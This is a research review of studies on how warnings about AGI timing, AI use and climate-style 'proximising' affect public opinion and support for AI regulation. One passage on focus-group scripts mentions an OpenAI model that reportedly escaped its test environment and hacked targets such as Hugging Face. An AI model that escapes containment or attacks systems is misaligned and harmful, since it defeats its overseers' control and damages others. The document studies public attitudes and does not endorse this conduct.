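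In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

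That jump exaggerates the change, because respondents chose among seven ranges and the median moved from "40–60%" to the next range up. The average, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

The audience was also unusual. About 180 people chose to attend an evening talk with that title, and half of those in the matched sample would already have put the danger at roughly even odds or worse. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the matched audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll of American voters in 2023. Agreement therefore had little room to rise. It reached 96% after the talk, while the share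 who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the argument. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the results from people who answered both surveys overstate how persuasive the talk was. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the paper evaluating it, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

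Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 percentage points. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. An hour of argument may well affect newcomers more than people who know the topic. But there were only 15 newcomers, and they had sought out the event.

The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers apply to a world without much regulation. A second question about the same danger under strict rules would have shown how much the audience thought regulation could help.

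Asking people whether a text has changed their minds gives even weaker evidence, because people who have just read a warning know what answer is expected. Noah Wilson, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, reported a pilot in which participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. By contrast, the randomised comparison in the mock-article experiment found a shift in support for regulation equivalent to about six points.

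### Using AI instead of reading about it

People may also learn what AI can do by using it. If powerful systems led the public to believe that AGI was close, using them would probably be part of the reason, so the effect of use on opinion matters.

Haslberger and colleagues tested this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three typical office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. A Canadian research institute and the Swiss government helped fund the project.

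Contrary to the researchers' predictions, using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs or more negative about AI. The ChatGPT group saw no greater risk that technology, or a person more skilled with it, would replace them. They were more likely to think AI benefits society, less likely to call it a threat to humanity, and less likely to support government limits on its use. Yet they favoured more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

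Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT group expected to gain from AI but thought others would lose out, and wanted the state to help those who did. They did not preregister this explanation, and people may have had other reasons. The more important finding for AI safety rules is that first-hand experience lowered support for limits on AI.

This result gives some reason to doubt that regulation will become more popular as AI systems improve. People who find a tool impressive and useful may expect more powerful AI sooner and still be less inclined to restrict it. However, everyone in the sample had already signed up for ChatGPT, and the 2023 version was far from AGI. A system that could do an entire job unaided might frighten the people who tried it.

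### Campaign messages

Campaigners have mostly tested which harm to talk about. Trippenbach and colleagues found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and extinction the least. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the five-country survey the paper uses, and a third works for Blue State, a campaign agency.

A randomised British trial had a similar result for warnings about extinction. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, preregistered the trial and ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, according to the forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Participants read about different harms from AI, and their willingness to act afterwards scored 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for human extinction.

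The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that scores are relative to it. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, one of the few measures of behaviour in these studies. But the post gives no figure for people who read no message, so the number who signed because of a message is unknown. The author, a technology founder, argues that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight, and that "a hypothetical superintelligence in 2030" is none of these. This is an inference from the ranking, since the post describes no version of the extinction message with a date.

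The post also compares a London protest about extinction risk, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes far less effort than going to a protest, so the comparison is weak evidence of how strongly people feel about either issue.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in the United States with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial to show their moment-by-moment reactions to a pro-safety script, which moved from current problems to future dangers and then to government action. Engagious' summary, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), does not name the client.

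In the July round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced them with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked targets including the AI platform Hugging Face. Engagious reports that participants now found catastrophic risks plausible, and that many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident.

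The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. The incident's own effect can't be measured, because the script changed in several ways at once, the groups were small and people weren't randomly assigned to them. It is still reasonable to suspect that people find a danger more believable when something like it has just happened than when an executive forecasts it.

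In the July round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The August script's proposals included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. If people in the wider population also support such policies whether or not they worry, most don't need to fear catastrophe to agree to safety rules, and predicting an earlier date for AGI would add little support.

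FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three randomised survey experiments that the institute ran between July 2022 and March 2023. The 7,867 participants, all American adults, read short messages about bias in AI before answering questions about policy. None of the experiments concerned catastrophe or the arrival of AGI. No randomised campaign test found for this report added a phrase such as "within a few years" to an otherwise identical warning.

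### What a date would have to add

Undated warnings clearly affect concern about AI and can slightly affect support for regulation. It is unknown whether they also change when people expect AGI, because none of these studies reports asking participants about this. Someone who reads that AI could end humanity may assume that the danger is close, because otherwise there would be no reason to warn about it. If so, adding "by 2030" to the warning might change little, and adding "by 2060" could even be reassuring.

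Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that adding a date to a warning would help only if it made catastrophe seem more likely, not just sooner. Their participants distinguished catastrophe from present harms mainly by how likely each seemed.

The best sign that timing can matter comes from Choi's 2023 experiment on news coverage, *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes*. Participants read about both the advantages and the drawbacks of AI, set in either the near or the more distant future. Those who read about the near future perceived greater risks but not greater benefits. The experiment varied when AI's effects would be felt rather than when AGI would arrive, and perceiving more risk is not the same as supporting regulation. Still, the result suggests that a date might affect readers more in a balanced article than in a text that is already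 alarming.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which researchers randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, chosen for its vivid scenario set in the near future. The others were a summary of fears about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay on the dangers of other technologies, and a magazine article that did not mention AGI. These texts differ in author, argument and style as well as timing, so any difference in how the experts reacted could have causes other than timing.

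A proper test would compare an undated warning with the same warning plus a near year, and it would need a large sample. If the undated warning raised support for regulation by 0.12 standard deviations, as the risk article did, and the year added another 0.06, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the year's effect. If the year added only 0.03, they would need about 17,400.

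## When the public expects advanced AI, and what rules it already supports

A warning that AGI will arrive by 2030 moves up the expected date only for people who expected it later. Others expect it sooner, think it already exists, or think it will never come. The size of each group depends heavily on how the pollster words the question.

Between May and July 2023, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis asked 1,099 American adults to guess how many years it would take to create the first AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. The survey, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023), is part of the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series. The institute is a research group that studies the risks of AI systems and promotes moral concern for them.

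In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024. Of the 4,046 people invited, 1,026 replied. The survey asked whether AI would ever lead to each of six developments. Only people who said yes to a development were asked when they expected it.

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting events) and members of the public in April and May 2026.

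| Survey | Development | Public's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues, US, 2023 | "Artificial general intelligence", undefined | Median 2 years; 34% said it already existed, 2% never |
| | "Human-level AI", undefined | Median 5 years; 23% already existed, 4% never |
| | "Artificial superintelligence", undefined | Median 5 years; 24% already existed, 3% never |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots doing all types of jobs as well as humans | 72% never; 13% within ten years |
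| | Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 66% never; 10% within ten years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI completing software tasks of eight hours or more, 80% of the time | Median 2037 |

### Why the dates differ so much

Americans' early dates in the 2023 survey may partly reflect how they understood the terms, which Pauketat and colleagues deliberately left undefined. Nearly a quarter of respondents said that superintelligence already existed, which is hard to believe if they meant AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks. They may have been thinking of ChatGPT. The 34% who said AGI already existed also lower the median, since only about another 15% of respondents had to name a date within two years for the median to be two years.

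The Swedish question included a demanding definition, since "all types of jobs" covers plumbing and nursing. It also first asked whether the development would happen at all, whereas the American question asked "how many years from now", which presumes it will. The American medians exclude people who answered "never". The median Swedish answer for AI doing all jobs is "never" with those people included and 11 to 15 years without them.

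Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When researchers were asked when every occupation could be fully automated, the date was 2116. Fors Connolly and colleagues accept that their own wording, which resembles the question about occupations, may have made Swedes more sceptical.

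The public can appear to expect advanced AI sooner or later than experts and forecasters do, depending on the question. In 2023, a survey question that did not define AGI got a median guess of two years from Americans, while forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI in 2032. In 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about eight-hour software tasks, the public's median was 2037, against 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The experts' median was 2050 for a strict definition of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. That definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The institute gives no figure for the public under this definition.

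The software question also shows how hard it is to interpret the public's dates. It used a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. Together, the public's two medians imply that task length would double within about eight months, then take another decade to rise from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half doublings.

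The experts' answers also imply a slowdown, but a much milder one. The public's answers may reflect the tendency to underestimate exponential growth that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, or people may have been guessing about a benchmark they had never heard of. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on that benchmark on 8 May, before the survey closed.

In a message test, "AGI by 2030" would give an earlier date than most Swedes expect, but a later one than a third of the Americans questioned in 2023 expected.

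### Whether people who expect AGI soon want more regulation

Researchers at the Sentience Institute have argued from the 2023 figures that if people expect AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence within five years, policymakers should expect greater public support for AI legislation. Menon and Zhang set out to test this assumption. The 2023 figures show that many people gave early dates for advanced AI and that many supported regulation, but not that these were the same people.

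The survey could have answered that question, because each respondent gave both a date and an opinion on regulation. But neither its original report nor a later analysis by some of the same researchers relates the two. The later analysis, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), uses demographics, trust in institutions and in AI, and perceived risk, but not expected dates, to predict support for slowing AI down and for banning its most advanced forms.

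Their results do help estimate a later step in the chain, from concern to support. After adjustment for the other factors, people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher on support for bans. The invented example at the start of the report used 0.3 for this step. Using 0.49 instead raises the message's total effect from 0.036 standard deviations to 0.059, which is about three percentage points on an evenly split question. A two-group experiment would then need roughly 9,000 people to detect the effect, instead of 24,000.

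Even that is probably optimistic. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation and that measuring everything in one survey can inflate the relationships. For example, people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both risk and support for bans, because agreeing with any of those statements raised the score. The slowdown measure included one statement opposing regulation, which partly cancels this tendency. That could explain the weaker relationship for slowdowns, although people who fear extinction may also have good reason to prefer a ban.

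The missing calculation would not be difficult, because the data from Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* are public. With 1,099 respondents, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as about 0.08. Comparing groups (people who think AGI exists, expect it within five years, expect it later or never expect it) would be better than fitting a straight line, because people who answer "already" and "never" may have quite different attitudes.

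The correlation could be positive because, as the Sentience Institute suggests, a close threat makes people want protection. It could also be positive only because anxious people are more likely both to expect AGI soon and to support regulation, in which case persuading a calm person that AGI is near might not change their support.

There are equally good reasons to expect a negative correlation. Enthusiasts may expect AGI soon and not want it delayed. People who think it already exists may be thinking of a chatbot they use every day and find harmless. In Bullock and colleagues' simplest model, which adjusted only for demographics, people with more exposure to AI and to stories about it were less supportive of a slowdown. People who expect strict regulation may also name a later date because they think the rules will work.

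The Swedish data suggest another, less obvious reason. People who expected one development early tended to expect the others early too, including the good ones. Among those who gave dates, expecting AI to do all jobs sooner correlated at 0.57 with expecting a major improvement in living standards sooner, and at 0.41 with expecting mass unemployment sooner. People seem to have a general sense of how fast AI is moving and apply it to both their hopes and their fears. Someone who comes to believe that AGI is near may therefore expect its benefits sooner, which weakens the case for slowing it down.

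Trends over time do not settle the question either. Between the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys, the median predicted date for sentient AI (AI that can have positive and negative experiences) moved closer, and support for banning its development rose from 58% to 62%. But ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and could have changed both answers, and the four-point rise is barely larger than sampling error. The next survey, in late 2024, included questions about when AI would become sentient and when its welfare would become an important social issue, but not about when AGI would arrive.

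### Existing support for regulation

Most respondents in the 2023 AIMS survey backed each restriction on AI in the table below. The percentages for the first five statements exclude people with no opinion, while those for the last two include them.

| Statement or question | Share |
|---|---|
| Support public campaigns to slow AI development | 71% |
| Support government regulation that slows AI development | 71% |
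| Oppose government regulation that slows AI development | 37% |
| Support banning AGI that is smarter than humans | 63% |
| Support a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 64% |
| Support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| Think AI development is too fast | 49% |

The Sentience Institute has an interest in these subjects, and Pauketat and colleagues say that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has called for treating AI development like nuclear weapons, inspired some of the questions. This helps explain why the survey asked about measures as drastic as a ban on large data centres, though it does not make the answers false.

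Other polls from around that time also found majorities for regulation, but of very different sizes. In November 2022 a Harris poll with MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found that 82% of American adults would support government regulation of AI. Two months later Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI and 41% against. People probably agree more readily with regulation in principle than with a new agency, since support is unlikely to have fallen by 27 points in two months.

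In 2023 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for measures against AI risks, found that 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. When its pollsters gave more detail, 72% still wanted a slowdown, but 15% wanted to speed up.

### People who agreed with both sides

In the AIMS table, 71% agreed that they supported regulation that slows AI, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. These add up to 108%, so at least about 8% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. This figure is approximate because the percentages leave out people with no opinion, who may have been different people for each statement.

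The overlap also limits how many people held a consistent view. If 8% agreed with both statements, 63% consistently supported the regulation and 29% consistently opposed it. A larger overlap would make both groups smaller. Consistent supporters outnumbered consistent opponents by 34 points regardless of the size of the overlap, so that lead is more trustworthy than the 71%.

The average answers show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), people averaged 4.90 for the supportive statement and 3.40 for the opposing one. If everyone had answered consistently, the opposing average would have been 3.10. Averaging the supportive score with the reversed opposing score gives 4.75, so a general tendency to agree probably added about 0.15 points to the supportive average. Some of the contradiction could be real ambivalence, but a simpler explanation is that some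 people skimmed a long survey and clicked "agree".

Asking people whether they agree with a statement may also overstate how many want a slowdown. When Pauketat and colleagues asked about the pace of AI development, 49% said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were not sure. Leaving out those who were not sure, about 60% thought it was too fast, compared with the 71% who supported regulation to slow it. Some people apparently supported slowing AI development even though they did not think it was too fast.

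Answers may also depend on the subject of the rest of the questionnaire. In the main AIMS survey of 2023, which focused on the moral treatment of AI, 62% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. In the supplement, which focused on risk, 70% did. The two surveys had different respondents, so the gap may not be due to the questionnaire alone.

Where respondents come from can make a similar difference. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a nationally representative American sample from late 2024 with one from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit study participants. A ban on sentient AI had 66% support in the representative sample and 57% in the Prolific sample. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 8% of the gap between the samples in general caution towards sentient AI.

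That nine-point gap is larger than the six-point effect of the 400-word warning described earlier. An experiment can still measure a message's effect in an unrepresentative sample, because all its groups come from the same pool of participants. But a difference in support between two surveys is not enough to show that the belief that AGI is near affects support.

### How much room support has to rise

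If 71% of people already support a rule, a message can raise support by at most 29 points. The 2023 figures are too low for this ceiling effect to explain much of why warnings barely change support for regulation, although it is a common explanation.

Suppose that people's enthusiasm for a rule follows a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain point says yes. A message strong enough to raise support from 50% to 56% would then raise it from 71% to about 76%, from 82% to about 86%, and from 93% to about 95%. High initial support reduces the message's effect by only about one point at 71%, but it becomes a serious problem at levels like the 93% agreement among Soares' Harvard audience, where few people were left to persuade.

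The percentage who agree also doesn't show changes in how strongly people agree. The average answer of 4.90 for regulation that slows AI was more than a standard deviation below the top of the scale, so many supporters could have agreed more strongly. Researchers who want to detect the effect of a date should compare average answers or the share who strongly agree, as well as the share who agree at all.

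People who do not already support regulation may be difficult to persuade. If up to 29% consistently oppose it, most of the apparent room for support to grow consists of people who have a reason to oppose it, perhaps because they distrust government or value the technology. Telling them that AGI is close does not answer either objection, and may strengthen the second.

The belief that AGI is near probably has the most room to raise the issue's salience, which Trippenbach and colleagues found to be low. Someone who already supports safety tests could come to care about them enough to change their vote, while still answering every question in the AIMS table the same way.

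### Whether present opinions will last

Some of this support may be too shallow to predict what people will think when governments propose actual laws. In the representative sample from late 2024, 48% of people reported none of the listed experiences with AI, which included talking to a robot or AI, reading a book about AI ethics and discussing the subject with friends. When asked, 38% were not sure whether sentient AI already existed. People in that position may be forming their opinion about banning sentient AI as they read the question.

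Bullock and colleagues warn that opinion on these subjects may change quickly as policies and technology change, and that their focus on risk may have influenced respondents' answers. Fors Connolly and colleagues say it is unclear how informed their Swedish respondents' guesses about dates are. Those respondents were more likely to expect uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than AI that does all jobs as well as humans (28%). These answers are compatible, since an AI could be dangerous without being able to do every job, but they do not suggest that respondents have settled expectations about AI.

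Real legislation would also come with costs, opponents and party labels that survey statements leave out. In the 2023 data, political orientation had no detectable relationship with support for a slowdown, and conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to support bans. If one party adopted AI regulation as its cause, some of the other party's supporters might turn against it, even if they had backed it in earlier polls. The attitudes people express after reading a near date for advanced AI in a survey may be just as easy to reverse.

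Shallow opinions can still be stable. Support for a ban on sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024, without the swings that random answers would produce. Expectations can be stable too. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale of technological impact, the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Superforecasters moved by 0.39 over the same period. If the public revises its expectations that slowly while the technology advances, a single forecast is unlikely to change them much.

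## Climate experiments on near and distant threats

Very few experiments have varied the timing in a message about AI, but climate researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether people support action more when a danger feels closer. They did so because climate campaigners had long suspected that people ignore threats that seem far away.

### The advice to make climate change feel close

Many communicators assumed that the public saw climate change as psychologically distant, meaning remote in time and place, unlikely, or a problem for other kinds of people. They responded by "proximising", or describing what climate change does here and now to people like the audience. They expected this to make the consequences easier to picture and more personal, which would raise concern and then willingness to act.

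A nationally representative survey of 1,822 people in Britain by Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) gave this idea some support. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* (Maiella, La Malva and colleagues, 2020), a review of 19 studies, reports that people who saw climate change as closer were more concerned about it and more prepared to cut their energy use. Concern explained part of the link between closeness and readiness to act, as the advice assumed.

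The same survey also weakened the case for the advice, because respondents on average already saw climate change as likely and close in time and space. It could not show whether people worried because the danger seemed near or saw it as near because they worried. Someone who worries about the climate may follow the news about it, notice local floods and conclude that the danger is near.

Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2015) found in surveys in Britain and Switzerland that perceived risks to distant places predicted support for climate policies better than perceived risks close to home. A message only about local damage could therefore leave out what makes some people want a policy.

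In *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* (2016), Brügger, Morton and Dessai also questioned the theory behind the advice. They argued that construal level theory implies that closeness changes how people make a decision, not how willing they are to act. In their two experiments, participants who focused on distant effects relied more on their scepticism when deciding which measures to support, while those who focused on near effects relied more on their fear. If so, closeness should increase support among people who are already afraid and have little effect on everyone else. But the predicted pattern appeared only for fear that participants reported, not for fear that the researchers induced, so the experiments support this account only weakly.

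### The departure-date experiment

The climate experiment most similar to varying AGI's arrival date is in *Here and now, there and then* (Rickard, Yang and Schuldt, 2016). It used "departure dates", a concept that Camilo Mora and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2013. After a region's departure date, its coldest year will be warmer than the hottest year in its past.

Rickard and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of six mock news articles, which gave a departure date of 2020, 2047 or 2066 for either New York City or Singapore. Maiella and colleagues report a sample of 376 people, 193 in New York State and 183 in Singapore, with average ages of about 20 and 22. Participants then rated how risky they thought climate change was, how they felt about it and how much they supported climate policies. The policy measure had 12 items, each on a ten-point scale.

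Maine Public, a broadcaster, published the New York article with the 2066 date. The article predicts severe heat waves, strained water supplies and more disease from mosquitoes. A long-time resident worries that he will no longer be able to walk to work. The article ends by explaining that large cuts in emissions could delay these changes by 20 to 25 years.

The article describes 2066 as "just over 50 years" away, so 2020 must have been roughly five to seven years away, about as far ahead as 2030 was for the people Menon and Zhang surveyed in 2024. Rickard and colleagues also changed the date while keeping the described harm the same, which is not possible with most AI warnings.

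Across the whole sample, the articles made little difference. Singaporeans felt more negative about climate change, saw more risk in it and generally supported climate policy more than Americans did, whichever article they read. American liberals also gave much the same answers regardless of the date and place.

American conservatives' support for climate policy was highest after they read about New York in 2066, the nearest place and the most distant date, according to the University of Maine release *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*. Maiella and colleagues attribute this result to liberals, probably by mistake, because the release, the journal article's summary and a later paper, *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*, all attribute it to conservatives.

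The result for conservatives rests on very few people. If a third of the 193 Americans were conservative, each article had about 11 conservative readers, and a difference between two articles would have had to reach roughly 0.9 standard deviations to be significant. Neither the article's summary nor the universities' releases give effect sizes. If the true difference were 0.2 standard deviations, the experiment would have detected it less than one time in ten, and any significant estimate would have been more than four times too large. Rickard and colleagues could have got more from the data by treating political orientation as a continuous scale, but the sample would still have included few conservatives.

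The lack of an overall effect is weak evidence too. With about 125 people reading each date, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was about 0.35 standard deviations, or about 17 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. That is more than twice the smallest effect Menon and Zhang could expect to find.

Rickard had expected that the 2020 date might cause "despair and a sense of helplessness". After seeing the results, her co-author Janet Yang similarly suggested in University at Buffalo's *Changing the message could help communicate dangers of climate change* (2016) that some dates might be "too close, too fear-inducing". Such a reaction would be fatalism, but the known outcomes do not include whether participants thought anything could still be done.

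At least two other explanations fit. Conservatives who doubted climate science may have disbelieved the 2020 threat but found the 2066 one debatable. Or they may have reasoned, sensibly, that a policy passed in 2016 could do little about a threat in 2020 but a good deal about one in 2066.

Menon and Zhang's most distant date, 2060, was also the one that raised worry, so there is now tentative evidence from two experiments that distant dates work better on some people. Neither experiment was designed to establish this, and Yang said that the climate result needed replication. A larger survey experiment with 700 Republicans varied the severity of natural disasters and their distance. Distance in time generally had no significant effect, but disasters that struck people like the respondents shifted climate attitudes by two to five percentage points.

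### Other experiments on time and place

Jones, Hine and Marks showed 333 Australians either a near or a distant version of a multimedia message about climate change. People who saw the near version were more concerned and more willing to cut their own emissions. According to Maiella and colleagues, the message worked by making climate change seem more certain and more likely to affect people like them, not by changing how soon they thought it would happen. If AI warnings work in the same way, campaigners gain more by making the danger credible than by saying it will come sooner.

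Other experiments that varied time had mixed results:

- Soliman and colleagues made distant effects feel close to 147 Canadian students. This did nothing by itself, but it raised intentions and reported behaviour when the students also learned that other people were acting.
- Wang and colleagues showed Australians a video about changing rainfall set in the past, the present or the future. The setting did not increase environmentally friendly behaviour, although closeness had predicted such behaviour in their surveys.
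- *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024) found that frightening messages made people recognise the problem and feel involved more than hopeful messages did when both described the near future. Neither outcome is support for a policy.

Experiments on geographic distance allow a cleaner test, because researchers can check whether a message changed how far away people think a place is. In Schuldt, Rickard and Yang's *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?* (2018), American participants did a visual task that made the Maldives seem relatively near or far. The near group judged the islands to be closer and described the effects of climate change there in more concrete language, but did not support climate policy more than the far group did.

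This rules out the usual explanation that the message failed to make the threat feel close. But Maiella and colleagues list only 251 participants. Even if all of them took part in one comparison, the experiment could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.35 standard deviations.

*Taking climate change here and now* (2018) describes a larger experiment with 1,086 adults. Liberals and conservatives disagreed less about climate change when they read about its effects on a close and familiar example. Their support for policy still followed their values and their general view of society, whichever example they read. As in the AI experiments, the message changed how people saw the problem but not what they wanted done about it.

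However, *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* found in a German experiment that people were less willing to take undemanding measures against climate change when its consequences were further away. Agreeing to a rule in a survey also requires little of people, so this result may be more relevant to AI polls than studies of demanding behaviour are.

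### Why surveys and experiments disagree

Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered meta-analyses in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* One pooled the results of 40 studies that measured how distant people felt climate change was, and the other pooled 34 experiments designed to make it feel closer.

| Type of study | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
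| Surveys: perceived distance and climate action | 36,305 | −0.24 |
| Experiments: making climate change feel closer and climate action | 57,855 | 0.03 |

In the surveys, people who felt further from climate change did less about it, but making it feel closer in the experiments had almost no effect. The experiments' correlation of 0.03 corresponds to a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations between the groups, or three percentage points on an evenly split question. If a near date for AGI had an effect of that size, Menon and Zhang would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting it when comparing two of their groups.

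Part of the gap probably arises because people who care about the environment are likely both to see the danger as near and to act on it.

Weak messages could also explain why experiments find smaller effects than surveys. If closeness caused all the difference found in surveys, a message that shifted perceived distance by only a quarter of a standard deviation would change action by 0.25 × 0.24, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is what the experiments found. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *“Going the distance”?*, note that experiments often fail to make climate change feel much closer. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, found that perceived distance responded inconsistently to changes in timing.

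Effects also varied widely around the pooled average of 0.03. Experiments that changed several kinds of distance at once had larger effects than those that changed one, and under the best conditions the correlation with personal intentions exceeded 0.10. A date changes only one kind of distance, so the pooled average may overstate the effect of a message that adds only a date.

Many participants in these experiments may already have felt close to climate change. Van Valkengoed and colleagues concluded in a 2023 review that most people already see it as important and timely (Lab Manager, *Most People Feel 'Psychologically Close' to Climate Change*). They also found that people who see it as distant are not necessarily less engaged (Malay Mail, 2023). Telling people that AGI is near would likewise do little to make it feel closer to those who already expect it soon.

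### The 63-country tournament

The largest test of climate messages found that presenting climate change as close helped slightly. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 interventions, chosen from 36 proposed by other researchers, on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

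Participants in the distance group read that climate change was already affecting every region, then about two recent disasters in their own part of the world. Americans, for example, read about the 2021 heat wave and hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Everyone in the group then used a list to pick the areas of life that climate change affects, and wrote about what it would do to them and their community if it were happening today. The negative-emotion group read scientific facts about the effects of climate change, written in a "doom and gloom" style.

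Vlasceanu and colleagues measured belief in climate change, support for nine policies, willingness to share a climate fact on social media, and effort on a tedious number-searching task that paid for real trees. Each range in the table has a 94% chance of containing the true effect.

| Outcome | Distance group against control | Negative-emotion group against control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, 0 to 100 | +2.3 points (1.6 to 2.9), the largest of the 11 | Smaller than +2.3 |
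| Policy support, 0 to 100 | Higher among people with moderate to high belief; average effect below +2.6 | No fall on average, but lower among people with low to moderate belief |
| Sharing on social media | Higher | 12.1% more (9.8 to 14.6), the largest of the 11 |
| Trees planted | Fewer | Fewer |

The message that made climate change feel close raised belief the most, and the gloomy message increased sharing the most. Among people who began with little belief in climate change, the first message raised belief but did not noticeably raise support for policy. Convincing sceptics that a danger is real and near is apparently not enough to persuade them that the government should act.

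Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the interventions that reduced tree planting took the longest to complete. The tree task came last, so participants may have planted fewer trees because they had run out of patience. Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that these messages may have made people give up, but a later study makes that explanation less likely. It gave 3,055 people in six countries a task that required physical effort, and the intervention that made climate change feel closer consistently increased the effort they put in to cut carbon emissions.

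Writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult in about 2055 raised policy support more than any other intervention, by 2.6 points (2.0 to 3.2), and it worked at almost every level of initial belief. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites this as further evidence for reducing distance, since the letter brings future generations socially closer. That is a fair reading, but the letter was set more than 30 years ahead, so it did not bring the danger closer in time. Participants also wrote about what they had done to protect the planet, which may have made them want to answer the policy questions consistently.

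Another intervention did use a near date. Participants imagined themselves in 2030, when it would be clear whether the world could still keep warming below 2°C, and wrote a letter of advice to their present selves. This raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief in climate change. The intervention combined the date with a vivid writing exercise, so it is unclear how much the date contributed.

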